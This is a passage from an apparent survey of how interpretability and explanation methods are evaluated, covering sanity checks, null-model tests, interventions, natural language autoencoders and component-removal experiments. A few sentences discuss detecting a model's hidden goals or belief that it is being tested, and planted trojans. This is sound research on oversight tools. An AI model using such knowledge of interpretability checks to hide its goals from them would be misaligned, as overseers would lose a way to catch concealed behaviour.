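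Their first argument is too strong if it means that people can't take part in the test at all. Anybody who can look up FIND's weights can check a claim about one of its features. Forward simulation also relies on people, but it scores their predictions against what the model does. The argument does rule out treating someone's approval of an explanation as evidence that it is accurate.

Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, accept this but think plausibility can serve as an intermediate measure if it varies with something the user needs to know, such as whether a prediction is right. They advise against making it the goal, because a method chosen for its plausible explanations will also explain wrong predictions convincingly. They cite a review in which plausibility was the most common criterion, used in 68 of 181 papers with quantitative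 evaluations.

Suppose a system diagnoses 80% of patients correctly and a doctor 75%. If the doctor accepts 60% of the system's answers, regardless of whether they are right, and otherwise relies on her own judgement, she will be right 78% of the time, less often than the system alone. Now suppose wrong answers come with less plausible explanations, so that she accepts 90% of the right answers and only 30% of the wrong ones. She then correctly accepts the answer for 72% of patients and makes her own diagnosis for 22%. If she diagnoses 75% of those correctly, her overall accuracy is 88.5%. With real explanations, plausibility tracks correctness less closely than this. For 16 explanation methods used with a brain-tumour classifier, Jin and colleagues found correlations of only about 0.3 to 0.4 between plausibility and the quality of the classifier's decisions.

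The imaginary system with the punctuation marks would score very well on this measure. Jin and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the explanations are reasonably faithful. So both papers need a separate test of faithfulness, and they agree that plausibility can't provide it.

### Randomising the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed a test of whether an explanation depends on what the model has learned.

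1. Compute a heat map for the trained model on some input.
2. Replace the model's weights with random numbers, either in all layers or in one layer at a time.
3. Compute the heat map for the same input again and measure how similar the two are.

A method whose heat maps hardly change is no use for debugging, because it would produce much the same heat map for a model that had learned nothing. A companion test trains a second model on shuffled labels and compares its heat maps with the original model's. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), these tests arose from the observation that some methods, including guided backpropagation, did not depend on the model's weights or its training data.

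For the function $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so new weights give a new explanation. But some methods multiply the gradient by the input. With weights of (2, −1) and an input of (10, 0), this gives the explanation (20, 0). Random weights of (0.5, 3) give (5, 0). If the software scales each heat map so that its largest value is 1, both become (1, 0). They match even though the method uses the weights, because the second input is zero, as the black background of an image might be.

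*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's results depend on the distribution of the data, and that guided backpropagation passed a modified version of the test. So a method can fail partly because of the images used. Passing doesn't show that an explanation is right either, because a method that reversed every good heat map, marking the least important areas as the most important, would still pass.

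The test also has to match the claim that the explanation is used to support. FIND's word clouds would fail a test that randomised only the final table of weights, but this matters only if someone takes the clouds as evidence of how the network uses a feature.

### Models with a known answer

Researchers can also build a model whose correct explanation they already know. They invent a rule, create data in which that rule determines the label, train a model, and check that the model follows the rule. Then they test whether the explanation method finds the rule.

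The modified test in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* uses images that each contain two objects, such as a digit and a shape. One model learns to name the digit and another learns to name the shape, so a good heat map should highlight different parts of the same image for the two models. Heat maps from both guided backpropagation and ordinary gradients did this. In 2022, Bastings and colleagues planted rules in text classifiers so that certain inserted words decided the label, then checked whether explanation methods ranked those words as important. Jin and colleagues mention a similar test with chest X-rays, in which only two of six methods responded strongly to a known misleading signal.

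A planted rule establishes which part of the input matters, but not how the network processes it. Tracr, a tool from 2023, lets a researcher know both. It compiles a human-written program into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network that modern language models use, so the researcher knows what each part of the network does.

These tests can catch an explanation that is convincing but wrong, which is difficult when nobody knows the right answer. However, the models may be unusually easy to explain, so success on them is weaker evidence than failure. Networks learn planted signals strongly, as Casper and colleagues' trojans illustrated, and a compiled network is probably tidier than one that has learned from data.

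### Changing a component and checking the prediction

Researchers can test an explanation of an ordinary trained model by using it to predict the effect of changing a component, then making the change and checking the result. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) illustrates this with a 2025 experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, who asked the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their analysis suggested that a feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". If so, replacing that feature with one for California should change the answer to "Sacramento", and it did.

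An intervention like this can refute a false claim about what a component does, even if the claim sounds plausible. It can still miss a component's role if a backup component takes over. It also can't distinguish between two descriptions that predict the same result. For example, a feature that is active for Dallas, Houston and El Paso might represent Texas or large cities in the southern United States. A researcher could test this by checking whether the feature is also active when the prompt mentions Atlanta.

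The Texas feature also belonged to a second network, trained to imitate the original in an easier-to-read form. Šekrst and Geld point out that the researchers measured the effect on the original model's answer, so the test was still partly independent of the imitation. If the imitation had misrepresented the original, the predicted effect would probably not have appeared.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In a standard analysis, activity in parts of its brain appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of places they tested. With a 5% threshold, 10,000 measurements of noise will produce about 500 apparent discoveries.

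Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, recommend an equivalent check for neural networks, which is to run the whole analysis on a network that has learned nothing. Suppose the analysis gives the trained network a score of $T_{\text{obs}}$, for example for how accurately a simple classifier, known as a probe, can read the sentiment of a sentence from the network's internal activity. The researcher makes $B$ copies of the network with random weights, trains a new probe on each, and records their scores $T^{(1)}, \ldots, T^{(B)}$. The p-value is

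$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)} \geq T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

If 7 of 100 random networks do at least as well as the trained one, $\hat{p}$ is 8/101, or about 0.08, so the finding would not be significant at the usual 5% level.

They tried this on BERT with 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Probes on every layer of the trained network predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. Words such as "awful" already indicate a lot about sentiment, and enough of this information apparently survives random layers for a probe to find it. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random networks.

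A third experiment probed Pythia-160M, a small language model, for the latitude and longitude of places. The researchers kept the trained token embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. This fell to about 38% after the random layers, but rose slightly after the trained layers. Most of the location information that the probe found was therefore already in the embeddings, though training had clearly added something by the last layers.

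This test is good for detecting findings that come from the input or the analysis rather than from learning. A finding can fail the test even when the information is present, since a network might well use sentiment that it gets directly from the words. Passing also doesn't show that the network uses what the probe found.

The test also matters for human judgements. Heap and colleagues, cited by Méloux and colleagues, found apparently interpretable sparse autoencoder features in transformers with random weights. Interpretability ratings in the SHIFT study were high, but without ratings of features from an untrained model, it is hard to say how much they depended on anything the model had learned.

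### What do bias heads measure?

*What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) describes a case in which strong correlations supported the wrong explanation and an intervention exposed the mistake. The study re-examined DiffHeads, a method that aims to find and remove the attention heads responsible for social bias in a language model.

The method asks a model questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy, while instructing it to play a persona. In one condition the model answers directly, and in the other it reasons step by step first. A response counts as unfair if it chooses a group and as fair if it declines or hedges. Each head then gets a score for each response:

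$$S_h = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\left[(\mathbf{W}_h\mathbf{z}_{r,h})\cdot\mathbf{v}\right]_+^2$$

Here $R$ is the set of tokens in the response, $\mathbf{W}_h\mathbf{z}_{r,h}$ is what head $h$ adds to the residual stream at token $r$, and $\mathbf{v}$ is a reference direction calculated from the response. The symbol $[\;]_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. For example, if a head contributes 2, −1 and 1 along the reference direction at three tokens, its score is (4 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 1.67. The method removes heads that score high on unfair responses but not on fair ones.

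Alam applied this to two open models, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and suspected that the scores might instead reflect response length, because declining usually takes more words than choosing a group. To check, Alam used the same scores to compare long responses with short ones, regardless of fairness. Across the heads, these results correlated with the fairness results at −0.950 on Qwen and −0.768 on Llama. Four further checks also supported this explanation.

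All of this evidence came from data in which unfair responses were nearly always shorter, so Alam added two prompts to break that link. Under one, Qwen had to choose and then explain in detail. Under the other, it had to answer in one short sentence. Qwen answered the same 60 questions under these and the two original prompts, and the ten selected heads stayed the same. The table shows how the heads' score correlated with response length and with the "unfair" label under each prompt.

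| Prompt | Correlation with length | Correlation with "unfair" |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | −0.679 | +0.780 |
| Reason step by step | +0.224 | +0.615 |
| Choose, then explain in detail | −0.277 | +0.387 |
| One short sentence | −0.025 | +0.725 |

With all four prompts pooled, the score's correlation with length was −0.758, which would have seemed to confirm the original suspicion. Within each prompt, the correlation was sometimes negative, sometimes positive and once almost zero. Alam calls the one-sentence prompt decisive, but its low correlation with length is weaker evidence than that by itself, because answers averaging ten tokens can't vary much in length. The score did still follow the label closely on that prompt. After allowing for length and label, the score was high for both the shortest responses (about 10 tokens) and the longest (about 384) but low for those in between,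 which would not happen if it measured length.

Ruling out length did not establish that the heads measure bias. Knowing which prompt the model had received explained 64% of the variation in the score, compared with 43% for length and 27% for the label. This is also only a correlation, and because the prompts differed in wording, format and the position of the instructions, the experiment can't show which of these mattered. With the one-sentence prompt, the "unfair" label also matched the presence of a word for one of the groups in 59 of 60 responses, partly by definition, because a response can only count as unfair if it names a group. These data therefore can't show whether the heads respond to unfairness or simply to the word "women".

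Removing the selected heads did not make the models fairer. On Qwen, the share of unfair responses was 76% before removal and 78% or 87% after it, depending on how Alam interpreted an ambiguous step in the original method. One version on Llama appeared to cut unfairness by 13 points, but 31% of its output could no longer be classified as fair or unfair. The removal had broken the model, so the drop should not be counted as an improvement.

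Alam also removed heads that scored high on fair responses but not on unfair ones, to test whether the experiment could detect an effect. This turned 8 refusals into choices on Qwen and 13 on Llama, with no changes in the other direction, so the experiment could detect an effect of this size. In one version on Qwen, removing the supposed bias heads had the same effect, which suggests that the score has more to do with refusing than with stereotypes.

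The study is small, using 60 questions to select the heads where the original used 2,516, and Alam could not check the reconstructed method against the original software. It shows that even a correlation of −0.950 can give little reason to prefer one explanation over another when the two are correlated in the data, but it doesn't rule out bias heads. Alam had predicted that the intervention would support the length explanation, and reports that two of the four specific predictions failed.

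### Identifying a state without explaining it

A natural language autoencoder describes a model's internal activity in ordinary English. Anthropic researchers introduced the method in 2026. One language model, the verbaliser, turns a list of activations $\mathbf{h}$ into a short description, and another, the reconstructor, turns the description back into a list $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, and the usual score is the share of variance that the reconstruction recovers:

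$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert \mathbf{h} - \bar{\mathbf{h}} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ is the average activity. For the Claude models that the researchers studied, the score was about 0.6 to 0.8.

Šekrst and Geld object that this score measures whether a description identifies the activity, not whether it is right about what the activity does. They imagine a description with two claims. The first is that the state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor. If so, deleting the second, or replacing it with a false claim of similar wording, would hardly change the score.

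Anthropic's own measurements suggest that accuracy helps the score, at least for claims about the input text. Deleting true claims about the text from descriptions made the reconstruction worse by more than deleting false ones did. But deleting a false claim related to the text did more harm than deleting an unrelated one, so related claims helped the reconstructor somewhat even when they were false. The researchers did not test claims about what the model was doing with the text.

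Interventions can test more than the score does. In one of Anthropic's experiments, the description suggested that Claude was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, reconstructed the activity from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activity. The line then ended with "mouse" about half the time, which is decent evidence that the activity influenced the rhyme. Similar evidence is weaker for a description such as "the model believes it is being tested", because activity that only reflected an artificial-looking prompt might respond to the interventions in the same way.

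Šekrst and Geld warn that independent checks are missing where they matter most, because researchers know a model's hidden goal only if they planted it themselves. This limits the second test above more than it limits interventions, since a claim about a hidden goal still implies that the model will behave differently when the relevant activity changes. They propose a similar test, in which a developer edits the explanation's clause about what the activity does and checks whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support that clause. If it does, the developer can use the difference between the two reconstructions to steer the model and compare the model's behaviour with the claim.

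The Anthropic researchers already treat the descriptions as hypotheses and check their main findings by other methods. So the objection applies mainly to people who assume a fluent description is correct because its reconstruction score is high.

### When several explanations fit

This may seem to assume that a model has one true way of reaching its output. Jacovi and Goldberg say that many faithfulness tests assume two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, though Jacovi and Goldberg don't necessarily endorse that assumption. Méloux and colleagues show what is wrong with it using a very small example.

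Suppose a model's input $X$ is either 0 or 1. Two components, $A$ and $B$, each copy it, and the output $Y$ is 1 if either component is 1, so $Y$ always equals $X$. The model could be explained as working through $A$, through $B$, or through both. If a researcher tests each explanation by switching off every component it leaves out, all three predict the output perfectly. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't identify a single one either, because $A$ alone and $B$ alone are equally simple.

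Setting a component to 1 regardless of the input does separate the explanations. The table shows how often each one gives the wrong output if $X$ is 1 half the time.

| Explanation | Ordinary inputs | $A$ set to 1 | $B$ set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ alone | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| $B$ alone | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Neither | 50% | 100% | 100% |

When $X$ is 0 and the researcher sets $B$ to 1, the model outputs 1, but the explanation that mentions only $A$ predicts 0. Only the explanation with both components predicts the output correctly every time.

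Méloux and colleagues build their statistical view of explanations on this idea. They treat an explanation $e$ as a simplified model that has to answer questions about the real one, and score it by its average error:

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q)\big)\right]$$

Here $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the real model's answer to question $q$, $S_e(q)$ is the answer the explanation predicts, $D$ is the size of the difference between them, and $\mu$ is the mix of questions the researcher cares about, many of which describe interventions. If the three columns of the table count equally, $A$ alone and $B$ alone each have an average error of 17%, "neither" has 83%, and "both" has 0%.

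Even if several mechanisms fit a model's ordinary behaviour, researchers can rank them by how well they predict the effects of interventions. Adding questions can only reduce the number of explanations that predict every answer correctly. In the bias-head study, for example, new prompts separated length from fairness but not fairness from group words. When several explanations still fit equally well, Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting all of them instead of picking one.

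The ranking depends on the choice of questions, and in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish two mechanisms. Méloux and colleagues also note that two incompatible explanations can both score well on one popular kind of intervention. A good score therefore supports an explanation only over the alternatives that the test could have distinguished from it.

Measures of faithfulness can also disagree about the same explanation. Suppose a classifier labels a review positive if it contains "wonderful" or "superb". For a review that contains both, an explanation highlights only "wonderful". One common measure tests whether deleting the highlighted words changes the prediction. It doesn't, because "superb" is still there, so the explanation gets the worst possible score. Another tests whether the prediction stays the same when only the highlighted words are kept.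 It does, so the explanation gets the best possible score. Both results are correct, since "wonderful" is enough for a positive prediction but not necessary for one. A developer who plans to fix the classifier by removing its response to "wonderful" needs the first measure, which shows that the fix won't change the prediction for this review.

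## How can one tell whether a removal worked because the judgement was right?

On a pragmatic view, a developer may not need to know why a removal worked. If a classifier works better without the twelve features that somebody chose to remove, the developer can use it whether or not that person understood the features.

The view is sound as long as the developer can measure "better" on the kind of data the model will meet. But a developer who has such data needs human judgement less. Yuksekgonul and colleagues reached an accuracy of 0.824 on the affected class by fine-tuning their image classifiers on examples from the test setting, compared with 0.719 after their participants' removals. Human judgement is most valuable when no such examples exist, but then the developer can't check the result and has to trust the judge. Whether that trust is reasonable depends on why the judge's earlier removals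 worked.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues call their participants' decisions "insightful" because accuracy rose, but accuracy can rise for other reasons. Removing almost any component might have helped, or the retraining that followed might have caused the gain. The judge may also have been right about the task but wrong about the component. For example, someone might reject a feature for hospital names because they believe it makes a classifier predict illness, when it actually makes the classifier predict health. Removing it still helps, because a diagnosis shouldn't depend on the hospital's name either way.

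A judge who relies on beliefs about the task does well only when faulty components also sound wrong for the task. Suppose a classifier relies on the sharpness of a scan, because clinics with newer scanners see healthier patients. A feature labelled "clear, well-focused image" sounds harmless, so the judge keeps it. The same judge will remove components that sound irrelevant but that the model needs, such as the suppressor variables described earlier. The developer couldn't predict either mistake from a good record on surnames and pronouns.

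### Removing something else instead

The simplest check is to remove the same number of randomly chosen components with similar activity and see whether the model changes as much. This is called a matched random control.

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, ran a careful version of this control. They asked Llama-3.3-70B ordinary questions while amplifying an unrelated sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature. In one case, they asked about probability and amplified a feature for body positions. The model began to write about standing and sitting, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability. Overall, the model corrected itself successfully in 3.8% of 4,877 responses.

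The researchers found 26 features whose activity differed between answers that matched their question and shuffled answers. Removing all 26 lowered the rate of successful corrections to 2.8%. They then used the same prompts and random seeds but removed random features that resembled the 26 in how often and how strongly they were active. This gave a rate of 4.2%, slightly above the original rate but within the margin of error.

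Matching for activity matters because most SAE features are inactive on any given text. Suppose an autoencoder has 20,000 features and 100 of them are active on a typical token. A random set of 26 would include an active feature only about one time in eight, so removing the set would usually do nothing, and almost any set of active features would look important by comparison. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) describes removing an equal-sized random set as a recommended and common practice, and averages the results over ten such sets. Averaging makes the control more stable, but most of the removed features would still be inactive.

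Removing a set of features can have a larger effect than a good control even if the researchers have described the features wrongly. McKenzie and colleagues had called their 26 features "off-topic detectors". If that were right, only features more active on off-topic text should matter, but roughly half of the 26 were more active on text that stayed on topic. When the researchers removed each half separately on 20 new questions, corrections fell by a similar amount. They now use the vaguer name "self-correction-associated" features.

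### Results that would count against a description

In *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, Hardy and Padó (2026) specified what effect a removal had to have for them to accept their description of the features. They searched six language models for features that detect grammatical errors, using pairs of sentences that differ by one word and of which only one is grammatical. For each of 13 kinds of error, they removed the features that were most active on the ungrammatical sentences relative to the grammatical ones.

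If these features detect errors and make the model assign lower probability to ungrammatical sentences, removing them should raise that probability, and by more than removing random features does. The probability of grammatical sentences should hardly change.

The features usually passed the comparison with random removal but failed the other conditions. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2, a small, early language model, removing 15 features raised the log-likelihood of ungrammatical sentences by 0.263 on average, while removing random features lowered it by 0.021. But removing the 15 features also raised the log-likelihood of grammatical sentences by 0.229, and this nearly equal effect weakens the evidence that they detect errors. Features for only one kind of error, in one model, met all the conditions with statistically significant results.

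The requirement that ungrammatical sentences gain more is hard to interpret because Hardy and Padó's formula compares the likelihoods of the two sentences after the removal, not how much each one changed. The result therefore also depends on which sentence the model preferred before the removal. The requirement that grammatical sentences stay the same doesn't have this problem, and the features failed it in most cases too.

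A person who rejects a feature as "about gender" could predict what removing it will do. The removal should change how the classifier responds when "he" is switched to "she" in a biography, but not how it responds to words like "surgical". If the developer writes this prediction down before removing the feature, testing it can show that the description was wrong even if overall accuracy rises.

### Separating removal from retraining

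When a developer removes components and then retrains, the final accuracy reflects both steps. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, measured the effect of each step separately. Six people marked unwanted concepts in two kinds of image classifier. One classification task was to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds in photographs where the background often indicates the answer. One kind of classifier, PIP-Net, had learned 100 to 200 concepts, each represented by patches of training images. The other, the post-hoc concept bottleneck model that Yuksekgonul and colleagues introduced, had only 10 to 30 named concepts.

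The table shows accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background.

| | PIP-Net | Post-hoc concept bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 71.9% | 25.8% |
| Concepts removed | 74.4% | 13.9% |
| Removed, then ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 33.2% |
| Removed, then retraining with reweighted images | 74.2% | 55.6% |
| Removed, then reweighting and altered images | 79.4% | 51.9% |

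Removing the concepts helped PIP-Net a little but cut the smaller classifier's score almost in half. People were right that a beach isn't part of a bird, but Enouen and Galhotra suspect that the smaller classifier had relied on the background and ignored most of the useful concepts, so it had little left to use after the removal.

For the smaller model, the same people's choices led to 13.9% or 55.6% depending on what happened next. Someone who saw only the higher figure would probably credit the judges, and someone who saw only the lower one would blame them. (The results also varied a lot between sessions, with a standard deviation of about 15 points for both figures.)

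Ordinary retraining partly undid the removals. After people rejected concepts such as "beach", "sea" and "forest", the retrained classifier gave large weights to "water" and "bamboo" instead. Birds were still correlated with backgrounds in the training photographs, and the classifier could still use that correlation through the remaining concepts.

The reweighting method avoids this by using people's choices a second time. For each training image, software records the activity $v$ of the rejected concepts and the correct label $y$. It then trains a small classifier to distinguish these real pairs from pairs with shuffled labels, and gives each image the weight

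$$u = \frac{\eta(y, v)}{1 - \eta(y, v)}$$

where $\eta$ is the estimated probability that the pair comes from the shuffled set. Suppose that $\eta$ is 0.2 for a waterbird on a beach, a common combination in the real data, and 0.8 for a waterbird in a forest. Their weights are then 0.25 and 4, so the unusual image counts sixteen times as much in training.

Enouen and Galhotra's main comparison lacks two controls. Running the same procedure on randomly marked concepts would show how much the choice of concepts contributes. Fine-tuning the original classifier for just as long, with every concept in place, would show the effect of the extra training.

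A simple adjustment made alongside a removal can raise accuracy more than the removal itself. Yuksekgonul and colleagues raised accuracy by 0.029 when they only removed a known spurious concept, and by 0.093 when they also scaled up the class's remaining weights to restore their original total.

Average accuracy can hide whether a repair helped or hurt the group on which the model does worst. Enouen and Galhotra repeated the experiment with a language model choosing the concepts. In the smaller bird classifier, removal alone raised average accuracy from 63.5% to 64.6% but lowered accuracy on the worst group from 25.8% to 2.5%. On a set of celebrity photographs, their full method lowered average accuracy from 76.2% to 68.7% but raised accuracy on the worst group from 8.7% to 51.3%.

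### When other components carry the same information

Removing a feature can also have little effect even when the judgement against it was correct. In another invented example, a classifier has two features that respond to gendered pronouns, and its error rate is 12 percentage points higher for women than for men. Removing either feature alone only reduces the gap to 11 points, because the other carries the same information. Removing both closes the gap. A person who rejects both features is right about each, but an experimenter who scored the judgements by removing one feature at a time would give that person almost no credit.

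Restoring the removed features one at a time reveals the problem. With both removed, putting either one back returns the gap to 11 points. This test is easiest to interpret before retraining, which may change what the rest of the model does.

In this example, the second feature already carried the information. A later component may also compensate for a removal by changing its output, as in the Hydra effect described earlier. In either case, a small effect of removal doesn't show that the removed component was doing little beforehand.

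In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) found that removing SAE features from GPT-2 had only partial effects. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a book to". Each feature was active mainly when one particular name was the right answer. Removing one such feature lowered the right name's score relative to the other name's by 0.67 on average and had almost no effect on sentences with other answers. With fifteen features removed together, the model was still right 98% of the time, which Munigety attributes to redundant pathways.

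Accuracy understates the features' importance. The average preference for the right name was initially 3.71, or odds of about 41 to 1 over the other name. A fall of 0.67 halves those odds but leaves the right name far ahead.

The average across sentences also understates the effect. The ten most selective features belonged to ten different names out of 16. If every name is the answer equally often, removing all ten should lower the average preference by about $\frac{10}{16} \times 0.67 = 0.42$, and Munigety measured a fall of 0.39. So on any one sentence, usually at most one of the ten removed features matters. The model can evidently do without that feature, but the experiment doesn't show what would happen if everything that carries the name were removed.

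Munigety also tested attention heads with activation patching, a restoration test that copies a component's activity from one sentence into the model's processing of another, in this case one with different names. Patching a single head in the tenth of the model's twelve layers restored 102% of the difference in the model's preference. The figure could exceed 100% because other heads shift the preference in the opposite direction, one of them by 54%. So a component that restores the whole effect may be only one of several that contribute to it.

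When the sentences were reworded, the features stayed active, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42. A person who inspected only the texts that activate a feature would have had no reason to expect this drop, so a developer should repeat a removal on reworded sentences before relying on it.

The features most specific to one name tended to have smaller effects, with a correlation of −0.56. If this held generally, people who prefer clean-looking features would tend to pick weak ones. But the correlation is based on ten features, and Munigety reports the effect of removing the feature for "Sid" as 0.34 in one experiment and 0.85 in another.

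Modest effects are common in image and video models too. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), removing one selected feature lowered the correct class's score by 0.098 on average, while random removals had almost no effect. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that removing the 50 features with the largest weights lowered an action classifier's accuracy by 2.8 points, while removing 50 random features did not lower it. The paper attributes the small loss to moderate redundancy. It also found that some ways of training the autoencoder concentrate the classifier's weight on fewer features, so redundancy depends partly on how the autoencoder is trained.

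### Adding a signal

Amplifying a component avoids part of this problem, since other components that carry the same information can't hide the effect just by remaining in place. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) chose this approach in *Many Are My Names* to study how a Gemma 3 model represents its default assistant character and the roles that users assign it. In a preliminary check, removing a single feature rarely changed the behaviour they knew it was connected with. They therefore pushed the model's activity along each feature's direction, then in the opposite direction, and compared the resulting texts.

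As they acknowledge, this takes the model outside its normal range of activity, so a feature may do much less in ordinary use.

Experiments that add a signal also need a random control. Danilov and colleagues kept a feature only if, in at least two of six groups of texts, it had a consistent effect on at least 10 of 12 texts. When they pushed along random directions with similar strength, 72%, 60% and 40% of the directions passed the same test at the three layers they studied. Consistency alone is therefore weak evidence that a feature has a particular function. The kind of effect was more informative, because none of the random directions made a role-played character behave like the default assistant.

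If removing a rejected feature barely helps, a developer could check the judgement by amplifying the feature instead. If that makes the suspected fault worse, and random directions of equal strength don't, the person may have read the feature correctly.

### Choosing by effect, and choosing from words

Researchers also need to compare people's choices with choices made without human understanding of the model. Software can choose which components to remove by measuring the effect of each removal, but it will keep spurious features if its data contain the same correlations as the training set. If the data come from the test setting, this procedure is the greedy benchmark that Yuksekgonul and colleagues used, but a developer without such data can't run it.

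Software can also estimate the effects, as SHIFT does. Guo and colleagues found that gradient-based estimates predicted the direction of a removal's effect far more often than probe-based ones. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares removing the same number of features chosen by a probe, by gradients and at random. A study of human debugging could add features chosen by people to this comparison.

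Another comparison group should know the task and read each component's label, but receive no information about what the model does with the component. If this group's removals work as well as those of people who saw the full explanation, the extra information made no difference.

Enouen and Galhotra's experiment with a language model comes close to this. When the language model chose concepts from their names alone, the full repair reached 58.3% on the worst group of bird photographs, compared with 51.9% when people chose. On another task, it reached 87.5% with the language model's choices and 89.3% with people's. These differences are small relative to the variation between runs. The people judging this type of classifier had also worked from a list of concept names, so the experiment gives no reason to think that their choices drew on knowledge of the classifier.

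A similar check works for researchers' own descriptions. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* sorts SAE features into categories by their behaviour, then tests whether a classifier can recover the categories from each feature's written label. If it can, the categories may add little information beyond the labels.

### Forty components

People who choose what to remove using their beliefs about the task can do better than a random control without any insight into the model. In an invented example, a classifier has 20 harmful components and 20 useful ones. Of the 20 components that look plausible for the task, 8 are harmful and 12 are useful. Of the 20 that look implausible, 12 are harmful and 8 are useful.

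Ana and Ben each remove 20 components, as the table shows. Ana removes everything that looks implausible, while Ben has learned something about what each component does.

| | Ana: harmful | Ana: useful | Ben: harmful | Ben: useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implausible | 12 of 12 | 8 of 8 | 10 of 12 | 2 of 8 |
| Plausible | 0 of 8 | 0 of 12 | 6 of 8 | 2 of 12 |
| All components | 12 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

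Ana removes 60% of the harmful components and 40% of the useful ones. Removing 20 components at random would eliminate half of each on average, so she beats the control. If removing a harmful component raises accuracy by one point and removing a useful one lowers it by one point, she gains 4 points, while random removal gains nothing on average.

But Ana removes the implausible components and keeps the plausible ones, whether they are harmful or useful. Among equally plausible components, she can't tell which are harmful. She has an advantage only because implausible components are more often harmful in this classifier. In a classifier where they were more often useful, the same rule would make the classifier worse.

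The quantity to measure is therefore the difference in removal rates within each level of plausibility $\ell$:

$$D_\ell = P(\text{remove} \mid \text{harmful}, \ell) - P(\text{remove} \mid \text{useful}, \ell)$$

Ana's difference is zero at both levels. Ben's is 58 points for implausible components and 58 for plausible ones.

A random control can include the same comparison if it draws as many components from each level as the person removed. Ana removed all 20 implausible components, so her control removes exactly the same ones and her advantage disappears. Ben removed 12 implausible components and 8 plausible ones. A random set with that mixture contains an average of 10.4 harmful and 9.6 useful components, and removing it gains 0.8 points on average, compared with Ben's 12.

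Other people, who see only the labels, should rate the components' plausibility. If the debuggers rated the components after studying the model, what they had learned might affect their ratings. Two levels of plausibility may also be too coarse, since a debugger who removes only the most implausible components could appear to have insight within the lower level. Because components can be redundant, the experimenter should measure harm by removing them in groups as well as singly.

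### Separating belief from insight

An experimenter can hold plausibility constant more directly by attaching the same label to different mechanisms. For example, the "clear, well-focused image" feature could count as evidence of health in one version of the scan classifier, and only help the classifier discount blurred scans in another. A separate group of people judges each version, and sees the same label along with evidence of what the feature does in that version. People who use the evidence should reject the feature more often in the first version, where it is harmful. If both groups reject it equally often, the evidence hasn't affected their decisions.

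The experimenter also needs the other comparisons to find out how much such insight improves the model. Each method should remove the same number of components, and the developer should retrain and test every version in the same way, on data in which the spurious correlation does not hold. The figures below are invented.

| How the components were chosen | Worst-group accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
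| No removal | 64% |
| At random, with similar activity | 63% |
| By software, from effects on ordinary held-out data | 62% |
| By people who saw only the labels | 76% |
| By people who saw the labels and evidence of effects | 78% |

If the original classifier scored 60%, retraining alone accounts for 4 points. People's beliefs about the task add 13 points over random removal, and the evidence about the model adds at most 2 more. A developer who only wants a more accurate classifier would be pleased with 78%. Someone deciding whether to trust the same judges with an unfamiliar fault would learn much more from the 2-point gain than from the overall score, provided there were enough judges and training runs to distinguish that gain from noise.

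Even a reliable result of 2 points could mean either that the judges ignored the evidence or that they could already identify nearly everything harmful from their existing beliefs, which left little to improve. Distinguishing these possibilities requires a classifier with harmful components that sound sensible and useful ones that sound wrong.
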